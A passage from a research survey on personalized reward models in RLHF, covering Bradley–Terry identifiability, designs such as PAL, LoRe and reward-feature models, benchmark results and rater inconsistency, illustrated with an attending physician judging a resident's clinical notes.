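and the Bradley–Terry probability that the rater chooses y is the sigmoid of that difference. So the comparison keeps only something that a study of ratings would have treated as noise, and loses everything such a study sets out to estimate.

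Suppose the resident writes two drafts of a note about a patient with chest pain, a fuller one that names an alternative diagnosis and a firm one that doesn't. The attending has doubts about the resident, and her six shared terms add up to 2.0. She values the fuller draft at +0.7 and the firm one at −0.3, so her scores are 2.7 and 1.7. The gap is 1.0, so she will choose the fuller draft with probability 0.73. A colleague who trusts the resident completely has shared terms that add up to 4.0 and the same taste in notes. His scores are 4.7 and 3.7, so the gap and the probability are the same as hers. Nobody could tell from their labels, however many they produced, that the colleague would leave the resident alone with the patient and the attending would not.

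Recording who made each judgment doesn't recover the missing information. A personalized reward model could include a separate term for every rater, for every pair of rater and learner, or for every combination of rater, learner and prompt. But each term would add the same amount to both answers' scores and cancel out when they are compared, so the labels would contain no information about its value. This follows from the general rule, stated by Liu and colleagues, that comparisons can identify only the parts of a reward model that affect differences in score.

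Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer doesn't help either. *ResponseRank* (2025) presents a method for learning from preference strength, which it models as the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score still changes nothing. It also notes that scores can be meaningfully compared only between answers, or features of answers, that are linked by similar comparisons in the training data. If no label compares a chest-pain note with a pneumonia note, the labels alone can't show which of the two the resident handles better.

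Absolute judgments restore the level. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two yes-or-no labels for each answer are enough, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and an answer clears the low one with probability 0.84 and the high one with probability 0.5. On a bell curve, 0.5 puts the average score at the high bar and 0.84 puts the low bar one standard deviation below it, so the average and the standard deviation are both 1. In the paper's experiments, though, the labels came from other reward models or from AI judges, and the bars were set by where answers fell in the dataset. An answer that clears such a bar is therefore good compared with the others but may still be wrong.

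Absolute scores also bring back the rater's severity. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses language models to judge other language models, reports that when a test is calibrated with one judge and scored by another, the difference in their leniency shifts the tested model's estimated ability by as much as 0.36 on the scale that the sigmoid converts into probabilities. Estimating each judge's leniency and subtracting it cuts the error to 0.06 or less, but only for the five judges in the calibration. A panel of judges cannot correct an error that all its members make. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which divides scores for AI models into parts much like those above, defines a judge's leniency relative to the panel's average, so any bias the whole panel shares becomes part of the model's estimated quality. For example, if every judge scores confident answers too highly, a confident model's estimated quality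 will be too high however many judges take part.

### What survives a comparison

A fault visible in only one of two answers does not cancel out when a rater compares them. If a model invents a citation in only one draft, raters who notice will choose the other, and a reward model can learn to give invented citations low scores.

The attending's months with the resident can influence her labels in the same way. She has learned to check this resident's drafts for missing alternatives, so she prefers drafts that include them. But a reward model fitted to her choices would treat this as her general taste in notes and score firm notes lower, even from trainees she trusts. To avoid this mistake, the model would need her judgments of several trainees' work, labeled by author.

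Preference labels don't reveal a fault that appears in every answer. If the resident always commits to a single diagnosis, both notes the attending compares have that fault, so the attending must choose between them for some other reason. Comparisons are therefore worst at detecting the most consistent faults. A developer who has kept the answers can still count how many contain a given error, but this means reviewing the answers again without using the preference labels.

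More survives when the answers come from two different models, j and k. The rater's severity and the difficulty of the task still cancel, but the difference now includes

learner(j) − learner(k) + relationship(i, j) − relationship(i, k) + learner-by-task(j, x) − learner-by-task(k, x)

along with the difference between the two particular answers. If the dataset names the models, these comparisons can show which one raters generally prefer, and whether a particular rater departs from the rest. Suppose raters as a whole choose each of two models half the time, while one user chooses the first 70% of the time over many prompts. That user leans toward the first model by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The user may like its tone, or may have caught the other model in several errors, and the labels would look the same. They also remain relative. Two models that each get a third of medication doses wrong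 could split the votes exactly as two models that never get one wrong.

Bramley describes a similar bias among examiners, who may favor scripts from their own board. Researchers can look for it by subtracting the predicted probability from the actual result in each comparison and checking whether the surprising results cluster around the judge's own board. In most studies, though, examiners aren't allowed to judge their own board's scripts. AI judges have biases too. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten language models scored selections that they or other models had made. On average they showed no significant preference for their own, but this average hid wide variation between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points.

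Differences in raters' ideas of quality also remain. Bramley notes that an examiner who keeps preferring scripts the others rank low may have a different idea of what makes a script good. The attending, outvoted nine to one, would look like such an examiner. A careless rater would too, so estimating rater reliability requires more than counting disagreements.

### Preferences and findings

Whether her dissent should count for more than one vote in ten depends on what the ten physicians were asked to provide. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under extension, they try to answer as the developers would. Under evidence, they provide information on matters the developers may be wrong about. Under authority, they represent the people a question affects and are therefore entitled to settle it, whether or not it has a correct answer.

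Coyne classes OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, mainly under extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly for agreeing with their judgments. Anthropic's early work fits the evidence model better, because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne gives "jury learning" as an example of authority, since a developer decides which groups of annotators should determine a classifier's output, and in what proportion.

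Each role calls for different annotators, different checks and a different way to combine their answers. When annotators judge whether a medication dose is correct, Coyne recommends treating them as evidence and choosing people who know about medication. Agreement between them is then a reasonable check, and a majority vote may be defensible. When the question is whether a community finds a phrase offensive, the annotators should reflect that community, and developers should preserve disagreement because they want to measure it. For the model's tone, Coyne mostly leaves the choice to the developers.

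The case for a majority vote on facts rests on a theorem by Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician, which assumes that voters judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. If nine independent annotators are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, as may happen when an error is hard to spot, the majority is right 27% of the time. The nine physicians who chose the firm note could easily all be wrong on such a question. The attending's vote deserves extra weight only if she has been right more often on similar cases, and checking that requires knowing how those cases ended.

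An ordinary preference label mixes these roles. InstructGPT's annotators had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could not tell whether to apply company policy, their own views or the community's. He recommends that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and collect each in the way that suits it, although developers would still have to decide how much each dimension counts. The attending could say separately which note she would rather read and which diagnosis she believes. A personalized reward model can properly be trained to match her preference between notes, but training it to match her diagnosis too would treat a claim that may be false as a matter of taste.

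### Three tests

Even a sound finding about one answer is still some way from what the attending knows, which concerns the resident's next patient. Anything proposed as a substitute for her knowledge should therefore face three tests:

1. Is the evidence about the learner?
2. Does it rest on verified outcomes?
3. Does it predict unseen work well enough to change supervision?

A simple way to apply the first test is to imagine a different learner with the same rater. If the record would apply unchanged to the new learner, it describes the rater. A stored note that the attending likes brief reports would still apply, but a count of the times this resident failed to mention a second diagnosis would not.

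The second test excludes evidence that consists only of approval, no matter how many people approved or how well a model predicts their approval. A later scan that confirms the diagnosis passes, as does a checked calculation or a chart review by a physician who doesn't know what the attending thought.

The third test requires predictions about work that wasn't used to build the record, and a decision that depends on those predictions. Suppose that going to the bedside takes the attending 15 minutes, that she would catch any error there, and that she would spend 300 minutes to prevent the harm from an error she missed. She should go when the chance of an error is above 5%. A record that raises her estimate for chest pain from 2% to 12% would change her decision, but one that raises it only to 4% would not, even if it is accurate.

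The certification examination in the study by Gray and colleagues comes closer to meeting the standard than the supervisors' ratings did. Its scores are about the doctor, don't depend on whether a supervisor likes the doctor, and predicted deaths among later patients. But the predicted difference in deaths was too small to decide whether a particular resident can be left alone tonight with a patient who has chest pain.

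## How reward models are fitted to individual raters

To personalize a reward model, developers need to know which preference labels came from the same person. Proposed designs differ in how the score depends on the rater and in how many labels a new rater must supply. Developers designed these models to predict preferences, not to measure a learner's reliability, but a rater's choices may still reflect some of what the rater knows about the learner.

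### Predicting each annotator's label

Researchers first modeled individual annotators in classification tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is hateful. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained one neural network that converts a text into a list of numbers and uses that same list to predict each annotator's label separately. When the predictions conflict, people will probably disagree about the text too. Jury learning, Coyne's example of annotators acting with authority, depends on predictions like these, because a developer choosing the jury needs to know how each member would vote.

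Annotators often label too few examples for a model to learn much about each one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one model per group. In its experiments, this worked better than using majority labels or training a model per annotator. Somebody like the attending, who disagreed with nine colleagues, fits badly into any of these groups.

### A model, a number or an inferred type

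The most direct way to personalize a reward model is to train a separate one on each rater's labels. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, warn that such models overfit, meaning that they learn accidental patterns in the few labels they have. In the benchmark from *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025), the median user had 22 labeled pairs in the data from PRISM and seven in the data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. An irrelevant difference between answers, such as which one has more commas, will match all seven of a user's choices by luck one time in 128, so about eight in 1,000 such differences would seem to explain that user's choices perfectly.

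A single reward model can learn from every rater's labels and take the rater's identity as an extra input. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) assigns each rater ID an embedding, a list of numbers that is trained along with the rest of the reward model. The model combines this embedding with its representation of the prompt and answer before it outputs a score, so the same answer can score high for rater 12 and low for rater 40. A new rater gets a generic embedding, so the answers they receive are not personalized.

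This design was inspired by crowdsourcing research, which treats each rater's label as a distorted view of a hidden correct answer. Li and colleagues also model raters individually, but they don't assume a correct answer, because they treat differences between raters as differences in preference. They acknowledge that assuming uniform preferences may be reasonable for factuality and safety, where people share the same criteria. But people who all want true answers can still differ greatly in how well they spot false ones.

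Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, don't need a rater number at all, only several labels from the same person. They assume that a rater's choices depend on a latent variable z, a list of numbers that nobody observes directly. In each round of training, a neural network called an encoder reads some of one rater's labels and outputs a probability distribution over z. The procedure draws a value of z from that distribution, and the reward model uses it to score answers as r(x, y, z). Training then maximizes

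average log-probability of the rater's choices, given z − divergence of the encoder's distribution from a standard one

The first part favors values of z that predict the rater's choices. The second penalizes the encoder for assigning an arbitrary code to every rater. For a newcomer, the encoder infers z from a few labels without further training. If the distribution over z is still wide, the system can ask the rater to compare the pair of answers that would narrow it most. The distribution reflects uncertainty about what the rater prefers, so it would narrow just as fast if the rater consistently preferred wrong answers.

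Poddar and colleagues also found that, because labels show only the gap between two scores, different users' scores could end up on very different scales. This made it harder to train another model on the scores, so the researchers added a step to keep them within bounds.

### Mixtures and shared criteria

Other designs describe each rater as a blend of a few types. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, build on the ideal point model, which dates from 1950 and assumes that people prefer whichever option lies closer to their ideal. PAL computes the ideal point of rater h from K prototypes that all raters share:

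ideal point of h = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If one prototype represents exhaustive notes and the other brief ones, a physician with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would lean toward exhaustive notes. Training uses all raters' labels to learn the prototypes and the distance measure, and a new rater needs only K weights. Because scores depend on distance, PAL can represent a rater who likes a note with two alternative diagnoses but not one with ten. In a second version of PAL, a rater's ideal also depends on the prompt.

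*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method used in recommendation systems. The method uses a table with a row for every rater, a column for every possible answer, and that rater's score for that answer in each cell. Almost every cell is empty, and the method fills in the missing scores by assuming that each row is a weighted mix of a few basis rows. Since nobody could list every possible answer, LoRe trains a neural network to compute the basis scores for any answer it receives. Each rater's weights, as in PAL, are never negative and add up to 1. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses LoRe but allows negative weights, so that one person can penalize what another values.

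### The reward-feature model

Barreto and colleagues developed a design with the same structure as LoRe at about the same time. In their reward-feature model, a shared network computes d features of an answer, and each rater has a weight for each feature. Rater h's score for answer y to prompt x is

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h = φ₁(x, y)w_h1 + … + φ_d(x, y)w_hd

Here φ(x, y) is the list of features and w_h is the rater's list of weights, or personal vector. Let Δ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) be the difference between the two answers' features. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

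P(h prefers y to y′) = sigmoid(w_h · Δ)

Suppose the network has learned two features of clinical notes, how fully a note states alternative diagnoses and how brief it is. (A real network would not name them.) The attending and a colleague compare two notes on the same patient:

| | Alternatives | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller note | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Firm note | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Attending's weights | 2.0 | 0.5 |
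| Colleague's weights | 0.5 | 2.0 |

For the attending, the fuller note scores 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.9 and the firm note scores 0.6. The gap is 1.3, so the model predicts that she will choose the fuller note with probability 0.79. For her colleague, the scores are 0.85 and 1.65, the gap is −0.8, and the probability is 0.31. A pooled model trained on an equal number of judgments of this pair from each of them would predict 0.55 for both.

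Training has to find the features and the weights together. Barreto and colleagues took Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google, and replaced its final layer with d outputs, one for each feature. Nobody tells the network what the features should measure. Whenever rater h chooses y over y′, training reduces the loss by changing the rater's weights:

new w_h = old w_h + α(1 − p)Δ

where p is the probability that the model gave to that choice and α is a small step size. Training also adjusts the network to move the chosen answer's features in the direction of w_h and the rejected answer's features the opposite way. Both changes are larger when the choice was more surprising. A rater's label directly changes only that rater's weights, but every label changes the shared features, so the features come to reflect criteria that many raters use. With too many features, Barreto and colleagues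 warn, the model may in effect split into separate models for each rater.

For a new rater, developers freeze the features and fit only the weights. This is logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum, and it can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Suppose a third physician starts with weights of zero and chooses the fuller note. The predicted probability of that choice was 0.5, and Δ is (0.8, −0.6), so a step with α = 1 changes her weights to (0.4, −0.3) and raises the predicted probability to 0.62.

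The model was also fitted as if the rater likes alternatives and dislikes brevity, although either preference alone would explain her choice. Having her choose between two equally brief notes, only one of which states an alternative, would help show whether she likes alternatives. Barreto and colleagues mention a parallel project by Shenfeld and colleagues that selects pairs for new raters based on how informative they are. In Barreto and colleagues' own experiments, 30 labels were enough for the model to adapt well to a simulated new rater.

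Barreto and colleagues interpret each feature as a criterion people use, and each weight as how much a rater values it. However, the labels don't determine the features uniquely. If the network instead output the sum and the difference of the two features in the table, weights of 1.25 and 0.75 would give the attending exactly the same scores. Freedman therefore cautions that such features are not inherently interpretable.

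The theory behind the model also suggests how to collect labels. With m raters who each give n labels, Barreto and colleagues' limit on the error for new users depends on

(1/m) × (variation within raters / n + variation between raters)

Extra labels from the same people reduce only the error from variation within raters, not between them. If both variances equal 1, the estimated average has a variance of 0.101 with 1,000 labels from ten raters, but 0.002 with one label from each of 1,000 raters. On this measure, developers should recruit as many raters as they can, although each person must still give enough labels for the model to estimate their weights. A clinical placement is nearly the opposite, with one supervisor observing the same trainee hundreds of times. The best data for modeling what people in general value may therefore include no rater who has known one learner for long.

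### Describing the rater in words

A personal vector is hard for its owner to check, so some designs replace it with a written description. Ryan and colleagues built SynthesizeMe to produce one from about 5 to 15 labeled pairs. A language model guesses which answer the user chose in each pair and explains why. The system discards the explanations that came with wrong guesses, repeats the process on different subsets of the labels, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts choices it has held back. The language model then turns those explanations into a persona, a short description of the user. The system uses the persona to select the past choices that best help predict others, and gives both the persona and those examples to the model that judges new answers.

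Ryan and colleagues point out that a label doesn't show whether the user cared about an answer's content or its presentation. They test whether an explanation helps predict choices, which is weaker than testing whether it is true. If a user keeps rejecting short answers because they contain wrong doses, "prefers detailed answers" may predict those choices well without being the reason for them.

PLUS, a system Nam, Wan and colleagues presented in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2025), trains both the reward model and a summarizer that describes each user. Training alternates between two steps. In one, the reward model learns to predict a user's choices from the summarizer's summary of that user. In the other, the reward model stays fixed, and reinforcement learning makes the summarizer more likely to write summaries that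 lead to accurate predictions. Users can read and edit the summaries.

PLUS can also read past conversations that contain no preference labels. In one, a user may have written that the assistant got a dose wrong last week, which is evidence about the learner. But training rewards the summarizer for including that detail only if it helps predict which of two answers the user will choose.

### Faster adaptation

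Much of the work from 2026 tries to learn more from a newcomer's few labels. Cai and colleagues use a weighted sum of shared functions, much like the reward-feature model, but also learn the weights from which every newcomer starts. During training, their method adjusts those weights in a few steps using some of a user's labels, then tests the result on the user's other labels. It then changes the starting weights and the shared functions so that the same few steps would have predicted those other labels better. It also gives more influence to users whose choices remain hard to predict. This could help an unusual but careful rater such as the attending, but it could also give more influence to a rater who chooses at random, because those choices are hard to predict too.

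*P-GenRM* (2026) instead sorts known users' preferences into clusters and uses these as prototypes for newcomers who have given little feedback. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) stores a user's choices in fast weights, a matrix W that belongs to that user and changes with each label:

new W = old W + ηv(k⁺)ᵀ − ηv(k⁻)ᵀ

The keys k⁺ and k⁻ are lists of numbers that represent the chosen and rejected answers, v is the direction the model's output layer maps to high reward, and η is a step size. After the update, answers with keys similar to the chosen answer's tend to score higher for this user.

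*PerSPL* (2026) trains a personalized reward model partly on the model's own predictions. It uses the model to score a large shared pool of answers, converts the scores into the probability that the user would approve, and keeps the confident predictions as extra training labels. These labels may help the model make fuller use of what the user has already revealed, but they can't add anything the user knows but hasn't revealed. If the model is wrong about the user, they may also reinforce the mistake.

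### What the training record leaves out

Most of these designs use only the information in the record that Barreto and colleagues proposed, which contains a prompt, two answers, the rater's choice and a number identifying the rater.

The record doesn't show who wrote the notes. Some datasets include authorship (PRISM names the model behind each answer), but the score r_h(x, y) depends only on the rater h, the prompt x and the text y. On Chatbot Arena, people choose without knowing which models they are judging, so they can't draw on past experience with a model unless they recognize its style.

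The model could accidentally capture some of the attending's knowledge of her resident through his writing style. If she compares notes by several trainees and his style is distinctive, the network might learn a feature that identifies his notes. Her weight on that feature would partly reflect what she thinks of him. But the weight would also affect the scores of anyone who writes as he does, and it would no longer apply to him if he changed his style.

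The record also leaves out whether the diagnosis was right. Physicians at two hospitals could make identical choices between identical notes, even if the diagnoses in the firm notes proved correct 95% of the time at one hospital and 60% at the other. The training records would be the same, so the same training procedure would produce the same reward model for both. Barreto and colleagues note that developers could add handcrafted features for agreed measures such as factuality. A feature based on verified outcomes would supply the missing information, but somebody would have to check the outcomes first, and a rater's weight on the feature would still describe only how strongly that rater's choices follow it.

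The record also doesn't show when each choice was made. Most of these methods would ignore dates even if they were included, because they add up the loss over all of a rater's labels, and the total is the same in any order. The fast-weight update handles labels one at a time, but it only adds and subtracts, so the order doesn't affect its result either, as long as the keys don't depend on earlier updates. But a supervisor needs the order to tell whether a resident is improving or getting worse.

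The attending's high weight on alternatives could therefore come from her taste in notes, her beliefs about good practice, her skill at noticing a missing diagnosis, or four months with a resident who hides his doubts. Any of these would produce the same vector if it led her to the same choices.

The size of the vector partly reflects how consistent the rater is. If the attending's weights were half as large, the gap between the two notes would fall from 1.3 to 0.65, and the model would expect her to choose the fuller note 66% of the time instead of 79%. Small weights may mean that a rater is careless, has mild preferences, or uses criteria that the features don't capture. Large weights show that a rater's choices are predictable, but those choices may still be wrong.

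### Preferences that change

Most of these methods fit one fixed set of preferences to each rater. *EXACT* (2026) finds that a person's preferences can differ between prompts and topics, and adapts by learning which attributes of an answer the person favors in each context. Such a method might learn that the attending wants alternatives in notes about chest pain but not in notes about pneumonia. Her resident is weak on chest pain, so this is probably as close as a preference model can come to what she knows about him. But the model would apply the same preference to a trainee who is excellent with chest pain.

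People also change their criteria as they gain experience. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) addresses this by inferring a person's reward function anew from recent examples, without retraining. It also uses the time a person takes to choose, since quick choices tend to indicate strong preferences, and proves that response times let the model recover reward parameters that choices alone leave undetermined. But no measure of preference strength, including response time, shows whether either answer is good. A slow choice also doesn't always indicate a weak preference, since a physician may be taking time to check a dose.

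Freedman addresses changes in a whole society's values. Her system keeps the shared functions fixed, periodically collects labels from new people, and fits only those people's weights. A jury of personalized reward models then votes on candidate answers, with older models dropping out as new ones join. She tested the system on simulated annotators with values from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Because the functions stay fixed, the system can give old criteria new weights but can't represent a criterion that was missing from its original data.

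Updating a reward model to track changes in the rater can also hide changes in the trainee. Suppose a resident starts to mention his doubts in every report, and by the fifth month the attending no longer minds if a note gives only one diagnosis. A model fitted closely to her choices would lower its estimate of how much she values stated alternatives, as if her taste had changed, when it was the resident who had become more reliable.

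## What personalized reward models have been shown to predict

Researchers usually test a personalized reward model by holding back some of a rater's choices and counting how many the model predicts. Guessing gets half of them right. But a hospital with a model fitted to the attending's choices would want to know whether the model's scores drop when the resident is wrong. The most carefully built test of personalization is designed to exclude that question.

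### Two sound answers to one question

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, took 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society. Each came from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to every question, one that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. A reward model succeeds on a pair if it scores the first answer higher. Five annotators also rated the answers from 1 to 5, and their average ratings in the three subject areas fell within these ranges:

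| | Answers that follow the list | Answers that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit to the user's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The two kinds of answer are about 3.4 points apart on fit but only 0.3 or 0.4 apart on factuality. The annotators judged fit against the written lists, and the users themselves never chose between the answers.

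The most accurate model was Gemini-3-Flash, acting as a judge with no information about the users. It picked the fitting answer for 75.94% of lifestyle questions and slightly fewer in the other two areas. Ma and colleagues explain that some personal criteria are things almost anyone would want, such as advice to talk to one's supervisor about a problem at work. Style also helps a little in predicting the fitting answer, since simple classifiers that used only features like sentence length or the frequency of common words were right 61% to 65% of the time. When Gemini-3-Flash could read the user's list of criteria, it got 98% to 99% right. The hard part is therefore inferring the criteria.

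Most models built for personalization did worse. Ma and colleagues trained several on labels from Chatbot Arena, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Accuracy across the three areas was 58% to 67% for the latent-variable method of Poddar and colleagues, 58% to 62% for SynthesizeMe and 49% to 51% for PAL, against 58% to 61% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With a smaller Llama model, the ordinary method reached 69% to 71%, more than any personalized method reached with either Llama model. But this is weak evidence against the personalized methods, which normally learn from a user's earlier choices. The data had only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt the methods to work without earlier choices. For example, they had PAL estimate a user's weights from the user's recent posts.

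Adding past posts did not reliably improve accuracy. When Ma and colleagues gave ordinary reward models a raw profile of ten past posts, accuracy fell. When a separate trained model first turned the posts into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level. Among the models fine-tuned for the task, profiles raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons using the larger Llama model but lowered it in 10 of 15 using the smaller one.

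Even a perfect score on this benchmark would not show that a reward model can recognize unreliable work. Both answers are nearly always accurate, so a model that checked only fit could get almost every pair right, even if it could not tell true statements from false ones. Catching every factual error would improve its score very little. If the hospital built the same test for the attending, with two correct notes on each patient, the test would contain none of the resident's mistakes, so a model's score could not depend on how often he is wrong.

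Higher accuracy on the benchmark also doesn't guarantee better personalized answers. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and then to train a small language model. They ranked the reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the resulting answers, then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training. Earlier benchmarks had lower correlations, but with only six models, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy produced the second-best answers both times.

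*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports a clearer success. It compared a personalized model with four general reward models on nine datasets, with each model picking one of 64 candidate texts. The personalized model's picks were closest to a reference text on all nine datasets, by 0.010 to 0.048 on a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. Closeness to a reference text again measures fit, and a text can share most of its wording with the reference and still get a fact wrong.

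### Gains measured mostly on simulated raters

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. Only one contains choices by real people, who compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers used only the five annotators who had labeled the most pairs. The second has invented users with fixed preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, and the third uses eight existing reward models in place of users. Unlike people, these simulated users never contradict themselves.

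Li and colleagues' method, which gives each rater an embedding, was the most accurate on all three datasets. It beat training a separate model for each rater by up to 6%. But with the five real annotators, nearly all the methods performed about equally well. A majority vote already matched each of these annotators 81% to 87% of the time, which left little to personalize.

One simulated user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs, which put this user in much the same position as the attending among her nine colleagues. A separate model captured this user's preferences, but the method from Li and colleagues captured them only partly, and the pooled model failed to capture them. The method with the best average may therefore lose some of what an unusual rater knows.

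Dong and colleagues also looked for side effects. They took a reward model already trained to judge safety and reasoning, trained it further on individual users' labels, and retested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark that covers both skills. Scores fell by up to 20% after training on the simulated users but hardly changed after training on the real annotators. Checking a diagnosis is more like judging reasoning than like predicting taste, so a model fitted to the attending could become better at predicting her choices and worse at recognizing a bad argument. Cai and colleagues also warn that a reward model trained only on one user's past feedback may amplify that user's extremes. But the study by Dong and colleagues had too few real raters to establish how large the gains or losses would be in practice.

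Ryan and colleagues tested a larger number of real people, 854 users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. A pooled reward model predicted 68% to 71% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 62% to 64% on PRISM. Three personalized methods, including PAL and the one from Poddar and colleagues, predicted 54% to 61% on Chatbot Arena and 54% to 58% on PRISM. The pooled model had an advantage in this comparison because it could also train on labels from people who had given too few to personalize a model. But adding SynthesizeMe's written personas to the pooled model changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error.

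The personas contained some information about their users. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and Ryan and colleagues asked an AI judge whether each persona matched that statement. With the largest Llama model, 56% of personas matched their own user's statement, while 46% to 47% matched a randomly chosen user's statement.

### Whether it matters who the rater is

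If a person's age, gender, race and education explained their judgments, developers could personalize a reward model without collecting many labels from anyone. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 annotators, who judged whether texts were intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each annotator's rating from the text alone, the text plus those four demographic facts, or the text plus an ID number for the annotator.

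Demographics improved predictions a little, and the ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID gave no benefit. The gain from demographics came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of the four demographic facts, which suggests that the model was using the combination as a substitute for an ID. Neither helped for annotators who were absent from the training data.

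*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) found the opposite. Adding demographics reduced the average error in predicted ratings from 0.88 to 0.79, and adding annotators' survey answers as well reduced it to 0.69. Adding ID numbers to both then raised the error to 0.74. An ID can help only when a dataset has enough labels from that person to learn from, which may explain some of the conflict. In the benchmark from Ryan and colleagues, past choices were also more predictive than demographics. The largest Llama model, used as a judge on PRISM, correctly predicted 58% of choices when given SynthesizeMe's selection of a user's past choices and 54% when given a demographic description.

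On balance, a rater's own record is better evidence than a demographic profile. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites work in which even a few labels per person were enough, provided the texts were highly controversial. The attending's demographic profile would not show that she has spent four months checking one resident's charts, so anything she learned from them could reach a reward model only through her choices.

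### Raters who disagree with themselves

A model can infer a rater's preference only if the rater has one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions. In each pair, one answer was written using stored facts about the person and the other was not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). They repeated 74% of the preferences that had been strong the first time.

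The highest accuracy a model could reach with these raters depends on why they repeated only 68% of their choices. If they were sure about some pairs and picked at random on the rest, a perfect model would predict 68% of their choices. If they instead had a mild favorite in every pair and chose it 80% of the time, they would still repeat 68% of their choices (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), but a perfect model would predict 80%. By the same reasoning, the limit for strong preferences is between 74% and 85%. The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people it had not trained on, so it may be close to the limit or well short of it. Its two largest weights were on the number of headings and the length of the answer.

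*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports larger inconsistencies. The researchers looked in PRISM for nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored more than once on a 100-point scale, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as a conflict. About 20% of all such pairs conflicted, but the median annotator's conflict rate was 56%. The overall rate may be lower because annotators with many repeats were more consistent. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

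Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish answers given without any real opinion, as with the greeting, from preferences that people construct on the spot. One annotator scored an AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. If so, a personalized model would be fitted to a preference that depends on what the rater happened to notice. The researchers accept that raters are probably more consistent when one answer is clearly better, but ratings can also vary widely on serious subjects. In a second dataset, an annotator gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently.

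People may also misreport the reasons for their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they noticed only 9% of the time. One participant praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors. This is a reason to be careful with methods that explain a rater's labels in words, though it doesn't mean the original choices were wrong.

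Wu also showed that bad labels can be hard to detect from accuracy. Reversing a tenth of the labels in a training set lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. When half were reversed, the labels contained no information, and using the model to select answers worked no better than picking at random. Yet the selected answers' scores still rose as the model chose from more candidates, and it increasingly favored long answers.

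Rater noise doesn't explain every failure. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked three annotators whether answers tailored to a user improved on generic ones. In 54.6% of cases, they judged the tailored answer no better. Reward models trained on these ratings reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings. The annotators' ratings correlated at 0.325 with one another, but averaging three people's ratings removes some of the noise. If their disagreements were independent, a model that perfectly captured what they had in common could reach a correlation of roughly 0.77 with their average. The annotators were not the users whose answers they judged, and the reward models learned from pooled ratings, so the 0.3 measures how well a model learns a shared idea of good personalization. The researchers suggest that a model fitted to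 each user might do better.

### What an expert's labels could teach

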